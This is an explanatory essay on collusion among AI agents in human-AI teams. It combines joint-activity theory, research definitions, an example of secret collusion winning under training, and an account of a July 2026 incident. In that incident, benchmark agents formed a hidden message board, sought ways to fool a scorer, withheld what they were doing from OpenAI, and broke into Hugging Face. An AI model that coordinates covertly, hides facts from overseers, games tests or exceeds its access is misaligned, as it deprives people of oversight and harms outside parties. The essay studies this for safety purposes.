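# Collusion among AI agents in teams of humans and AI

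## Joint activity and what its members owe each other

Collusion among AI agents is coordination that some members of a team hide from others who ought to know about it, and that works against the team's goal or the people left out. It can arise wherever people share work with several AI agents, because the agents can exchange far more messages than a person has time to read and often check one another's output. Judging whether members of such a team have wronged one another requires knowing what they owed each other. Psychologists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) developed an account of these obligations in the 1990s and 2000s. They studied joint activity, in which several parties depend on one another's actions and intend to coordinate them.

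An agent is an AI model running in software that lets it take actions and send messages over many steps. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The software treats some of the model's output as commands (open a file, run a program, send a message), carries them out and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next step. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. People can often read it, though it may be very long and may omit things that shaped the action.

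A hypothetical team of four makes accounting software. A human lead decides what to build and when to release a new version to customers. A coding agent writes the changes. A testing agent runs a set of tests on the changed program and adds tests where it finds gaps. A reviewing agent reads the changes and test results for the lead and recommends that the lead accept or reject the changes. The lead is a human member of the team because they take part in the work, unlike the company's owner, who only commissions it. On an ordinary day the lead reads the summaries and a handful of files, a small part of what the three agents produce.

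### Joint action and common ground

The theory grew out of the study of conversation. In *Using language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that talking is a joint action, something people do in coordination, like a waltz or a piano duet. A pianist may play the same notes alone and in a duet, but in the duet every choice of tempo and loudness depends on the other player. The coding agent could likewise write the same lines of code on its own, but as a member of the team it has to consider what the testing agent will run and what the lead expects to find.

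Such coordination rests on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and take each other to share. In *Common ground*, the fourth chapter of the same book, Clark adopts a definition from the philosopher David Lewis. A proposition *p* is common ground in a group if there is some basis *b*, such as a scene or an announcement, for which three things are true:

1. every member has information that *b* holds;
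2. *b* indicates to every member that all the others have that information too;
3. *b* indicates to the members that *p*.

Clark's example of common ground is a father and son examining a conch shell on a beach. Each sees the scene, each can tell that the other sees it, and both can tell from it that there is a shell between them. The second condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the lead sends each agent a private note that the next release must not alter customer records. All three agents then have the rule, but none has reason to assume that the others have it. If the lead instead posted the rule in a channel that all four visibly follow, it would become common ground.

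As Clark points out, only an omniscient being could say what is in two people's common ground, and each of them acts on an individual belief about it. A father and son might both believe they have agreed that the son will be home at six, because each left a note that the other never read. One person can also deliberately mislead the other about what they share. To get his son to a surprise party, the father says that the neighbours have a new dog to show him. The son now thinks they share a belief about a dog, and the father has to keep track of both what his son thinks they share and the fact that his son is wrong.

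A speaker's obligations to a listener depend on the listener's role. Clark distinguishes the participants in a conversation, including side participants who are not being addressed at that moment, from overhearers, who have no rights or responsibilities in it. A speaker must make sure that side participants can follow, but may treat overhearers as he pleases and even disguise his meaning from them. If agents discuss a failed test in a channel that the human lead also reads, their obligations to the lead depend on which role the lead has. As a member of the team, the lead is more plausibly a side participant.

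A conversation can be hard to follow without anyone hiding anything. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) opens with two anesthesiologists talking during an operation. The senior one walks in, looks at the monitors and remarks "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the patient's heart is beating fast. The junior one answers that this is better than "nice and bradycardic", which tells his colleague that the original problem was a slow heart and that the fast rate came from correcting it. Outsiders would miss nearly all of this. The two doctors can be brief because they have good common ground, and agents that have worked through the same files may well write to each other in a similar shorthand.

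### The basic compact

Klein, Feltovich and their co-authors Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods extended Clark's account from conversation to relay races, highway traffic and the coaching of high-school football. In their view, an activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and staple the halves together are working in parallel rather than jointly. Parties who meet both criteria enter into what they call a Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to support coordination.

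They illustrate it with a convoy of two cars, an example from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she lives nearby, so Bob will follow her. The first thing the two owe each other is to align their goals to some degree. They do not need the same destination, since drivers on a highway coordinate well enough when their only common goal is to arrive safely. Alignment requires concessions, so the next obligation is to relax some of one's own short-term goals. Alice drives more slowly than she would like and gives up a shorter but more complicated route. In the software team, the coding agent might finish its own task sooner by leaving a change undocumented, but under the compact it writes the documentation because the other members need it.

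Each party is also expected to help maintain common ground, including by acknowledging signals, telling the sender how they understood them, and indicating what they are about to do in response. When common ground fails, the parties are supposed to notice and repair it. For example, if Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice should not assume that he now knows his way and drive off.

Finally, a party may abandon the joint activity, often for good reason, but must tell the others. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, turns on the emergency blinkers to warn everyone nearby that the car will temporarily not behave as they expect. Likewise, if the testing agent cannot run a group of tests and stops trying, it must say so plainly.

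The parties have to keep renewing the compact, and it can be weak or strong. It is also hard to arrange through a third party. If a friend tells Alice that Bob will be following her, and Bob never hears whether she agreed, he may conclude that she is lost when she takes a few odd turns down side streets. Teams of AI agents often start in roughly this position. An operator writes separate instructions for each agent, and the agents begin work without having made any commitment to one another or to the lead.

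Beyond common ground, Klein and colleagues name two requirements for coordination. Interpredictability is the ability of each party to predict what the others will do, which gives each a duty to be predictable. Directability is the ability of one party to change what another is doing when circumstances or priorities change. They credit directability to Christoffersen and Woods (2002), whose *How to make automated systems team players* pairs it with observability. Users must be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they see a need to intervene. The ability to stop a coding agent at any moment is of little use to a lead who can't tell when to stop it.

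### How common ground breaks down

Even good teams gradually lose common ground, because members see different data or interpret the same data differently. Klein and colleagues doubt that procedures can wholly prevent this. One pattern turned up so often in the incidents they examined that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. Party A believes that party B knows something, but B does not know it and does not know that he is supposed to. So B does not ask, and A takes the lack of a question as confirmation that B knows.

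One of their cases is a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The airline's dispatcher filed a flight plan, and after take-off he noticed a line of thunderstorms across the route. He briefed the captain, who agreed to a detour, and cleared it with air traffic control. The matter seemed settled, so he turned to the other aircraft he was responsible for, about thirty of them.

The flight passed into the area of a second air traffic control center, which rejected the detour and returned the aircraft to its original route. The controllers there were concentrating on north-south traffic along the east coast of Florida and did not have complete data about the weather that worried the captain. The captain assumed they had the data and had considered the storms, so he accepted their instruction without objecting. Nobody told the dispatcher, the one person who could have explained the reason for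 the detour, that his decision had been reversed. The original route trapped the aircraft south of the storms, where it circled and waited for a gap until fuel ran low. The crew then flew through the weather to reach Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

Klein and colleagues analyse the error with Clark's "joint action ladder". For a message to succeed, the recipient has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Reasoning down the ladder is usually safe, because somebody who acts sensibly on a message has probably read it. Reasoning up is risky, because a message's arrival shows very little about whether anyone understood it. The captain reasoned up the ladder when he inferred from the second center's handling of the flight plan that its controllers understood the reason for the change.

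Honest answers can contribute to the same error. In a flight simulation with a staged fuel leak, the captain suspected a faulty gauge. A real leak would have made one wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. He was fighting to keep the aircraft level, but he was succeeding, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew needed another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

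The same thing can easily happen in the software team. The testing agent skips a slow group of tests and records the omission in a log. The reviewing agent receives only the line "all tests passed", assumes that the full set ran, and recommends acceptance. What each agent passed on is true of the tests that ran, but the lead assumes that the reviewing agent has checked the log, and ships the software.

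### What machines would need to be team members

In the same year, four of these researchers and Robert Hoffman turned the theory into requirements for machines in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004). The examples in the right-hand column below apply these requirements to the software team.

| Challenge | What the machine must be able to do | Example |
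|---|---|---|
| Basic compact | Accept the joint goals and its own role, and signal when it cannot or will not take part fully | The testing agent reports that it skipped the slow tests |
| Adequate models | Track what the others intend and whether they are in difficulty | The reviewing agent notices that the coding agent has rewritten one file five times |
| Predictability | Act neither capriciously nor out of sight, and anticipate the others | The coding agent keeps to the files the lead expects it to change |
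| Directability | Let others alter what it is doing | The lead stops a change halfway |
| Revealing status and intentions | Make its state, goals and next steps obvious | The coding agent announces that it is about to change the database |
| Interpreting signals | Read the others' signs of status and intention | The coding agent treats a hesitant reply from the lead as doubt |
| Goal negotiation | State its goals and revise them with the others | Lead and agents drop a feature to keep the release date |
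| Collaborative planning | Treat every plan as provisional | The testing agent proposes a new order of work after an early failure |
| Attention management | Point others to what matters without flooding them | The reviewing agent lists one serious defect ahead of forty trivial ones |
| Cost control | Keep down the effort that coordination demands of everyone | The lead receives half a page instead of the full log |

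Klein and colleagues drew many of their examples from aircraft cockpits, and they describe one simulator study at length. Pilots in the study had programmed altitude limits for a landing when air traffic control moved them to a parallel runway. When they entered the new runway, the flight computer silently deleted the limits. A human copilot would have kept them, since nothing about them had changed. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what the computer had done. Of the 14 who eventually noticed, 12 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

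*Ten Challenges* concluded in 2004 that no automation existing or in prospect could fully enter into the kind of compact that people make with each other. It allowed that agents might one day be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, literal-minded and poor at anticipating what others need, although some researchers would reserve the word "teamwork" for people. Part of this judgment is out of date. The paper was written with flight computers in mind, and route planners that could not find a traveller the "least confusing" way because they had no information about what the traveller already knew. An agent built on a present-day language model can ask about that, explain its plan in ordinary English and restate an instruction to check that it has understood. The paper's first challenge also requires an agent to signal when it is *unwilling* to take part fully. That requirement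 still matters, because a fluent agent will not necessarily meet it.

Both papers note that software agents had already had some limited success at coordinating with each other, but that coordination between agents and people lagged behind. Programmers gave the agents a formal model of shared intentions, under which an agent that failed at its task would notify the others. *Coactive Design* (2010), a later proposal in the same tradition, treated the interdependence of people and agents as the critical feature around which to design a system, and held that it should guide how designers build autonomous capabilities.

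### Bad faith

Nearly all of this theory explains how people who mean to cooperate fail to do so. The dispatcher, the captain and both sets of controllers all wanted the aircraft to land safely. Even Klein and colleagues' section on "defections" from the compact is about a party who drops out, perhaps reasonably, and whose signal fails to reach the rest. They treat this as another form of the fundamental breakdown, in which the others still believe that the compact is in force.

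They also ask how visible a defection is, which matters for bad faith as well. A relay runner who refuses the baton is noticed at once, but a football game contains so many hidden signals that it can be hard to know the state of the compact among all the players. In general, the more closely one party's action depends on another's, the sooner a lapse shows. The lead of the software team is therefore badly placed to notice one. The coding agent and the testing agent each find out within minutes when the other fails to deliver, but a careless or slanted review may do no visible damage until customers have used the program for weeks.

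Klein and colleagues mention malice once in the main text, in a passage on directability. They recommend policies, meaning limits on behaviour that a system enforces from outside the agent, so that "malicious and buggy agents" cannot exempt themselves. Such a policy can keep the coding agent out of the customer database, but it is much harder to write one that makes an agent tell the lead something the lead does not know to ask about.

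In a later essay, *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, Clark argued that parties to a joint activity each commit themselves on condition that the others do too, and in doing so give up some control over their own actions. That exposes them to exploitation. It also exposes them to overcommitment, because each step they agree on adds to a stack of commitments that a person can escape only by letting the partner down on all of them. Clark's example is Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter urged volunteers to give what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to another person. Most commentators interpret the results as obedience to authority. Clark saw volunteers trying to negotiate their way out of a joint activity with a partner who disregarded what they said. In one standard version, 65 percent went on to the maximum shock, compared with 20 percent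 when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. The difference fits Clark's reading, since a telephone leaves less room for negotiation, but an authority on the telephone is also a weaker authority, so the figures are consistent with both explanations.

Unlike Milgram's volunteers, the lead of the software team may not know that there is a dispute. Suppose the slow tests did run and failed, and all three agents have the result but none of them reports it. To the lead, this looks the same as the fundamental breakdown, because the lead does not know that a fact is missing and so does not ask for it. In this case, however, the agents know that the lead lacks the result. Reading back a message or watching for confusion helps when whoever discovers the gap wants to close it, and these agents have left it open. Among themselves, they may still be keeping every part of the compact, with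 aligned goals, predictable behaviour and prompt repair of any misunderstanding.

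## What counts as collusion in a human-AI team

Most definitions of collusion would cover the three agents that kept the failed tests from the lead. The definitions differ on less obvious cases, partly because the researchers who wrote them were studying different things: hidden messages, simulated markets, games, and agents that shared answers on a public wiki. A definition for teams that include people also has to cover what the agents owe those people.

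### The definitions in use

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) distinguish collusion from secret collusion in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. Agents collude when they coordinate in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended. Their collusion is secret when they also use steganography to conceal the nature of their interaction from whoever oversees them. Steganography hides a message inside text or data that looks ordinary to anyone else who reads it. Two agents that only talk in a private channel are therefore not engaged in secret collusion, however much they hide there. One of the parties can be human, as in the paper's opening illustration, where a model slips confidential investment information to a user past the system that monitors its output.

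In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study agents that share a single task, such as assigning software tickets or transferring hospital patients. They define collusion as a subset of the agents forming a coalition that steers the result away from the intended objective while otherwise continuing to cooperate on the task. The coalition has its own objective, which the designer cannot see. Their formal test measures only how far the outcome falls short of what the agents achieve in normal operation, so a large enough honest mistake would also meet it. They pair the test with a language model that judges the agents' conversations.

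*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), a study of simulated markets, defines collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a legal paper, defines it as "covert or coordinated cooperation" at the expense of competitors, consumers or society, so the cooperation need not be secret. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) use a definition that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023, under which members of a coalition gain from acting together and someone outside it loses.

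The loosest of these definitions comes from the Nightingale researchers. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (September 2026), they described about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as belonging to OpenAI. They wrote that the agents had colluded, by which they meant cooperating to gain an advantage on a task in a way the developers did not intend.

Three conditions recur in these definitions: some members coordinate among themselves, they withhold something, and their actions conflict with someone else's goals or interests. In a team, the agents have to withhold something they owe the human members, and their actions have to conflict with the team's goal or with those members' interests. No definition in the table combines all three conditions in that form.

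| Definition | Coordination within a subset | Withholding | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues: collusion | Required | Dropped | Follows from breaking the designer's rules |
| Motwani and colleagues: secret collusion | Required | Required, by steganography | Same as above |
| Nakamura and colleagues: in words | Required | Applies to the coalition's objective | Required, with the intended objective |
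| Nakamura and colleagues: formal test | Requires only the ability to coordinate | Dropped | Required, as a measured loss |
| *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* | Required | Requires secrecy, whether or not anyone had a right to know | Required, as harm to another party |
| Zeng and Rudzicz, after Foxabbott and colleagues | Required, with a gain for the coalition | Dropped | Required, as a loss to someone else |
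| collusion.wiki | Required | Dropped | Replaced by an advantage the developers did not intend |

### Coordination within a subset

Suppose the coding agent and the reviewing agent are two copies of the same model. The coding agent rounds a currency conversion the wrong way, and the reviewing agent misses the error because it would have rounded the same way. The lead believes the code has been independently checked, and customers receive invoices that are a cent out. Yet neither agent adjusted its behaviour to the other's, and they would have made the same error if they had worked at different companies. The lead can fix the problem by having a different model review the code, but not by cutting off communication between the agents, since they never used it.

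*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) excludes such cases by requiring that colluding agents communicate, explicitly or implicitly. It classes agents that don't communicate as merely coordinating or cooperating. How much this excludes depends on how broadly one reads "implicitly", since an agent can learn what to expect from another just by watching it work. A test of dependence is easier to apply, namely whether each agent acted as it did partly because of what it expected from the other. The two copies fail this test. A reviewing agent that passes bad code because it expects a favour in return meets it, even without sending a message.

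The same paper objects to definitions that divide agents into winners and losers. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No agent was worse off from the collusion, and none was clearly better off except by the measure of success that OpenAI had given it. Agents also change roles, and one that conceals a fact may later report another. Both points apply to the software team. A reviewing agent that leaves out the failed tests may gain nothing anyone can identify, but the lead still doesn't learn about the failures from its review. It therefore makes sense to define collusion without requiring that the coalition profit, and to apply the word to episodes rather than to agents.

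### What the agents owe the human members

Secrecy alone is a poor test of collusion, because the lead never reads most of what the agents write. The duty to repair common ground, part of the basic compact, is a narrower test. The lead decides what to release, so the agents must tell the lead any fact they have that could reasonably change that decision.

A commenter on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, doubted that anyone can spell out such a duty. The commenter argued that an instruction to disclose everything is useless, a list of things to disclose is hardly better, and an instruction to disclose whatever is surprising invites gaming. This is a serious difficulty for an operator who has to write instructions in advance, but less so for someone judging an episode afterwards, who knows both the fact in question and the decision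 it bore on. Failed tests, for example, clearly bear on a decision to release software.

A terse private format is usually harmless by this standard. To save time, the coding and testing agents might shorten their messages to codes and file numbers that the lead can't understand, much as the two anesthesiologists did. The lead isn't entitled to understand every exchange, but the agents must translate faithfully when asked, and must write plainly from the start if the lead has told them to. A private format also makes real concealment easier, so an operator may well forbid it. Breaking that rule would be wrong even if the messages contained nothing of interest.

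An open log that nobody reads is harder to judge. Suppose again that the testing agent skips the slow tests and records this in a file that the lead can open. The omission cannot be common ground unless the lead looks there. If the testing agent has good reason to think that the lead checks the log, its silence elsewhere is an ordinary misunderstanding. If it knows that the lead never opens the file and that the omission matters, recording it there does not fulfil its duty. If the reviewing agent also knows all this and leaves the omission out of its summary on the same understanding, the two have withheld the fact together, even though the file was open to the lead. The wiki that the Nightingale researchers found was also public, and most of its contents still are.

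The lead can also authorise a secret. Suppose the lead asks the testing and reviewing agents to plant a fault in a practice copy of the program, to see whether the coding agent notices, and tells them to keep quiet. They coordinate and conceal, but the lead knows about the check and had the authority to approve it. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter drew a similar line for a monitor that watches an agent on behalf of a person. The monitor and the agent are colluding if they agree to keep something from the person, but the monitor is not colluding against the agent when it reports to the person, provided the agent knows that it reports. So the coding agent should know that the lead orders surprise checks, but it need not know when.

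Agents can also break a rule without hiding anything. For example, the coding and testing agents might agree, in the channel the lead reads every day, to skip a compulsory second round of tests to meet the deadline. This is collusion in the broader of Motwani and colleagues' two senses and in the Nightingale researchers' sense. But the lead sees the message and can overrule them. Calling it collusion would blur the practical difference between open and hidden rule-breaking, because a lead facing open disobedience needs the power to stop it, not better detection.

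The Hugging Face attack shows how much depends on this condition. The commenter who objected to the LessWrong essay's title holds, as dictionaries do, that collusion is a secret agreement. A reply in the same discussion noted that people had called the attack collusion even though, according to the investigators, the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to evade detection by humans. However, agents can withhold something they owe without trying to hide it. Roughly 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped to investigate. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. If these agents owed OpenAI a report, they all failed to give it, but an agent that never thought of telling anyone did something less serious than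 one that thought of it and decided against it.

### Conflict with the team's goal or the members' interests

According to the LessWrong essay's discussion, friends who secretly plan a birthday party for someone are not colluding unless that person hates the party. An equivalent in the software team might be three agents that secretly compile a history of the project as a present for the lead. They coordinate in secret, but the secrecy does not harm the lead.

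A secret plan that affects the product, however, can undermine the lead's interest in deciding what goes into it, even when the plan serves the lead's interest in a correct product. For example, the agents might discover that the lead has entered a wrong tax rate and agree to correct it without telling the lead, to spare them embarrassment. Customers get the right figures. But the lead may have told the accountants about the old rate or may have had a reason for it, and will sign off a release without knowing what is in it.

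If people always have an interest in being informed, then every act of withholding conflicts with their interests, and the conflict condition excludes nothing. Even the birthday present would count as collusion. The condition should therefore require a conflict with a specific interest, such as the lead's interest in making a decision that belongs to them. By that standard, the hidden tax correction is mild collusion, but the present is not.

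The LessWrong essay argues more generally that "collusion" is not a distinct kind of behaviour, just cooperation that the speaker disapproves of. In its example, an agent tries to break into a data centre, and a monitor catches it and alerts human auditors, who shut it down. From the agent's point of view, the monitor and the auditors have colluded against it. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) had already defined collusion as "undesirable cooperation".

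Much of this is right. Nobody could tell from the pattern of messages alone whether a group of agents was colluding or merely working well together. The essay's inference that developers will struggle to train agents to coordinate on large programming tasks without also teaching them to coordinate where they should not is plausible, though no experiment in the essay shows it. In a team, though, the standard is less arbitrary than the speaker's taste, because the members' shared goal and roles settle many questions about what each member may keep from the others. The agent that breaks into the data centre had no right to anyone's help with the break-in, so the monitor breaks no agreement by reporting it.

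### Whether collusion needs intention

In everyday use, collusion is something that people do on purpose. Philosophers have worked out in detail what it is for several people to have a purpose together, and their theories provide a demanding version of the idea. Michael Bratman's account, which he set out in *Shared Intention* (1993), builds a joint purpose out of individual ones. Two parties share an intention to do something, *J*, if:

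1. each intends that the two of them do *J*;
2. each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that mesh;
3. all of this is common knowledge between them.

In Bratman's usual example, two people paint a house together. If one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, and neither will give way, their plans do not mesh. The second requirement also excludes coercion. A gangster who plans to take a rival to New York locked in the boot of a car intends that they both get there, but not through the rival's own intention to go.

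In the case of the failed tests, Bratman's account requires each agent to intend that they jointly keep the result from the lead, one to leave it out of the test report and the other to leave it out of the review, and each to know that the other is doing so. An exchange in which they agreed who would omit what would be good evidence of this. Without one, an investigator has to infer several layers of intention from behaviour. The main objection to using Bratman's conditions here is therefore that agents could meet them, and do serious damage, without anyone being able to establish that they had met them. The chain of thought is of limited help. Some researchers treat it as a stand-in for a model's beliefs and intentions, but *AI Deception* (2025), a large survey, says that nobody knows whether such reasoning amounts to genuine intention. The survey nevertheless describes the analysis of intentions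 as essential in some cases, such as when an agent's written reasoning points to strategic manipulation.

Stated intentions also shift with the wording of a request. Zeng and Rudzicz offered models a secret channel to one other player in a game and described it as unfair to the rest. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. When the researchers described the same channel in neutral terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every offer and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 58 percent. The neutral description did not mention unfairness, so a strict test of intention might find that neither model colluded, even though the other players would have been at the same disadvantage.

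In *Walking Together* (1990), Margaret Gilbert considers two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object, which would make no sense if they merely happened to be going the same way. Gilbert explains this entitlement by a joint commitment to walk as a unit. Neither person can cancel the commitment alone, and each owes the other the conduct it requires. On this account, the obligations are not moral, and they hold even if the joint project is bad. Agents that jointly committed to hiding a test result would therefore owe each other silence, even though they also owe the lead the truth.

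Something like this happened in the Hugging Face attack. In an exchange quoted by Axios, one agent proposed contacting a real person through compromised access, another vetoed the idea, and the first replied that it would obey. The first agent treated the veto as binding, but that doesn't show it was bound. Bratman has argued against Gilbert that two people can share an intention while each makes it clear to the other that neither is under any obligation. There is more reason for doubt with AI agents, because a model that has learned from human writing will produce the language of commitment in suitable circumstances, and it's unclear what it would mean for one program to have the standing to reproach another. Gilbert's account may still predict how such agents behave, even if it is wrong about their obligations to each other.

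The alternative is to leave mental states aside and define collusion by what it does. Motwani and colleagues show with a short calculation how it could arise without any intent to deceive. They suppose that an agent's objective *J* is the sum of a main goal *g* and some side conditions *h*, for instance that it make money and not commit fraud. Collusion improves the score on *g* whether or not it is secret. The agents lose points on *h* only if someone catches them. Say that honest work earns 10 points, that collusion adds 3, and that the penalty is 5:

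| Conduct | *g* | *h* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Open collusion | 13 | −5 | 8 |
| Secret collusion | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Secret collusion scores higher than both honest work and open collusion for any numbers that fit the two assumptions. (The paper also ranks honest work above open collusion, which holds only if the penalty exceeds the gain.) Training that rewards *J* will therefore favour secret collusion if the agents ever discover it, even if none of them wants to deceive anybody.

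*AI Deception* gives three criteria for recognising such a pattern. It treats a false or misleading signal as strategic when the signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, recurs in similar circumstances, and measurably changes what the receiver does. The survey is about deception, but the criteria apply readily to collusion. If the agents leave out failed tests mainly when a failure would count against them, do so release after release, and thereby get the lead to approve software the lead would otherwise have rejected, their intentions hardly matter to whether this counts as collusion.

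These marks require many comparable cases and, ideally, a controlled experiment, but a lead usually has only one bad release and its logs. A functional definition could also include habits that nobody would call collusion. For example, testing agents might report bad news briefly because users had rated brief reports more highly, and those reports would show all the marks. The requirement that agents coordinate excludes some of these cases, because it rules out habits that an agent would show with any partner.

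On balance, the functional approach is the better basis for a definition, because the human members lose the same information whether or not the agents meant to withhold it, and often no one can establish what the agents intended. Evidence of intention still matters after collusion is discovered. An agent that planned a concealment may plan another, so a lead would reasonably respond differently than if the concealment were a by-product of training.

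### Tacit and explicit collusion

Competition law has dealt with a similar problem for more than a century. Firms collude explicitly when they agree, usually in secret, to keep prices high. They collude tacitly when, without any agreement, each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it cuts. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and the Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel conduct is not by itself a conspiracy. European Union law goes somewhat further and forbids "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement, but it still allows firms to adapt intelligently to what they see their competitors do.

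AI agents have colluded both explicitly and tacitly in simulations. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models with instructions to maximise their profit, and none to collude, used an optional chat channel to fix prices. One seller suggested to another that all of them ask 63 in the next round. A study by Winston Wei Dou of the Wharton School and two colleagues, reported by Fortune, found tacit collusion among trading bots in simulated markets. The bots earned more than competition should have allowed because all of them refrained from aggressive trading. Motwani and colleagues cite older work by Calvano and colleagues, in which simple learning algorithms came to collude with no explicit channel for communication. They also cite Abada and Lambin, who suggest that such results may come from incomplete exploration of the alternatives rather than from sophistication.

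The case for requiring an agreement is largely practical. The lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that firms in a concentrated market can't help taking account of each other, and that a court could hardly order them to set prices as if their rivals did not exist. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that tacit collusion is a kind of agreement too, and that customers pay the same inflated price in either case. Posner's objection is stronger when the parties are programs. A ban on talking prevents much of the collusion among human managers, who usually have to talk to keep a cartel together, but programs that can predict each other may be able to collude without talking.

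Turner's argument is much weaker inside a team. Suppose that over several hundred changes the reviewing agent has become lenient with the coding agent, which writes notes that make reviewing easy. Neither agent has proposed this, and each would be stricter if the other were. No court could sensibly order two firms to forget what they know about each other, but the operator of a software team can replace the reviewing agent, rotate it between projects or wipe its memory of past reviews. Firms also do not have to explain to customers how they set prices, whereas the reviewing agent's job is to tell the lead how good the code is. The law's reasons for tolerating tacit collusion therefore do not apply to teams, and a definition of collusion for teams need not require an agreement.

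### A working definition

Members of a human-AI team collude when they coordinate without telling others they should tell, and the coordination works against the team's goal or those others' interests. Coordination means that each participant's actions depend on what it expects the other participants to do, whether or not they exchange messages. Collusion doesn't require that the participants benefit or that anyone prove their intent. The definition covers the failed tests and the secret tax correction. It excludes the two copies with the same rounding error, the harmless shorthand, the surprise check that the lead ordered, the open decision to skip tests, and the birthday present.

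The duty to disclose gives no clear answer about the lenient reviewing agent if its standards have drifted so gradually that the change doesn't show in its records or its reasoning. The agent should warn the lead that its reviews have become less strict, but it can hardly withhold a fact it doesn't know. Arguably, it should have checked its own consistency, but that would extend the duty to disclose into a duty to find out. How far that duty goes depends on the team's instructions to the agent.

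People can also belong to the coalition. If the lead had told the agents to hide the failed tests from a second human member, such as the person responsible for customer support, the lead's approval would excuse the agents only if the lead had the right to decide what that colleague may know. Whether the lead has that right may be obvious in a company with a clear chain of command, but there may be no answer in a volunteer project or a team that spans two companies.

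Finally, it can be unclear whether there is a team at all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working through tests, and no human member depended on their output from day to day as the lead does. OpenAI had commissioned the work and was entitled to know what its agents were doing, but it is debatable whether it had entered into a joint activity with them. If it had not, it was entitled to a report because it had authority over the agents, not because they owed it one as a fellow team member.

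## Agents that cooperate with each other and leave people out

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 each started out alone. OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof of success. The instructions allowed no other way of getting the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, many of which ran for days, and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

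Many of the agents had an impossible task. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the tests, nobody can reach the flag through the specified weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include their chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

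### The message board

The agents installed software from the same internal repository, where some of them noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that could find no legitimate way to solve its task realised that it could leave short messages there, and it asked the other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

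Agents had already been leaving messages in the repository by late June. OpenAI erased those messages on 6 July, when it recreated the repository after an outage. Newly launched agents were communicating again two days later.

Within hours, the agents on the new board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they hesitated to use it. They had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not obtained the flag in the intended way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to mislead the scorer they imagined. People at OpenAI could have corrected the agents' shared belief, but they took no part in the conversation on the board.

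The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The company hosts data from many AI projects, including records of similar tests, and some agents looked to it for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. In total, about 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined, though some may have stayed only briefly. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

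### How the agents treated each other

The agents on the board did for each other much of what the basic compact requires. About ten hours after the first message, a newcomer introduced itself to the board's founder. It had the same task but could do much more work before its run ended. It asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, the kind of handover that the controllers who sent the Miami flight back towards the thunderstorms never received.

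The newcomer became the board's main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

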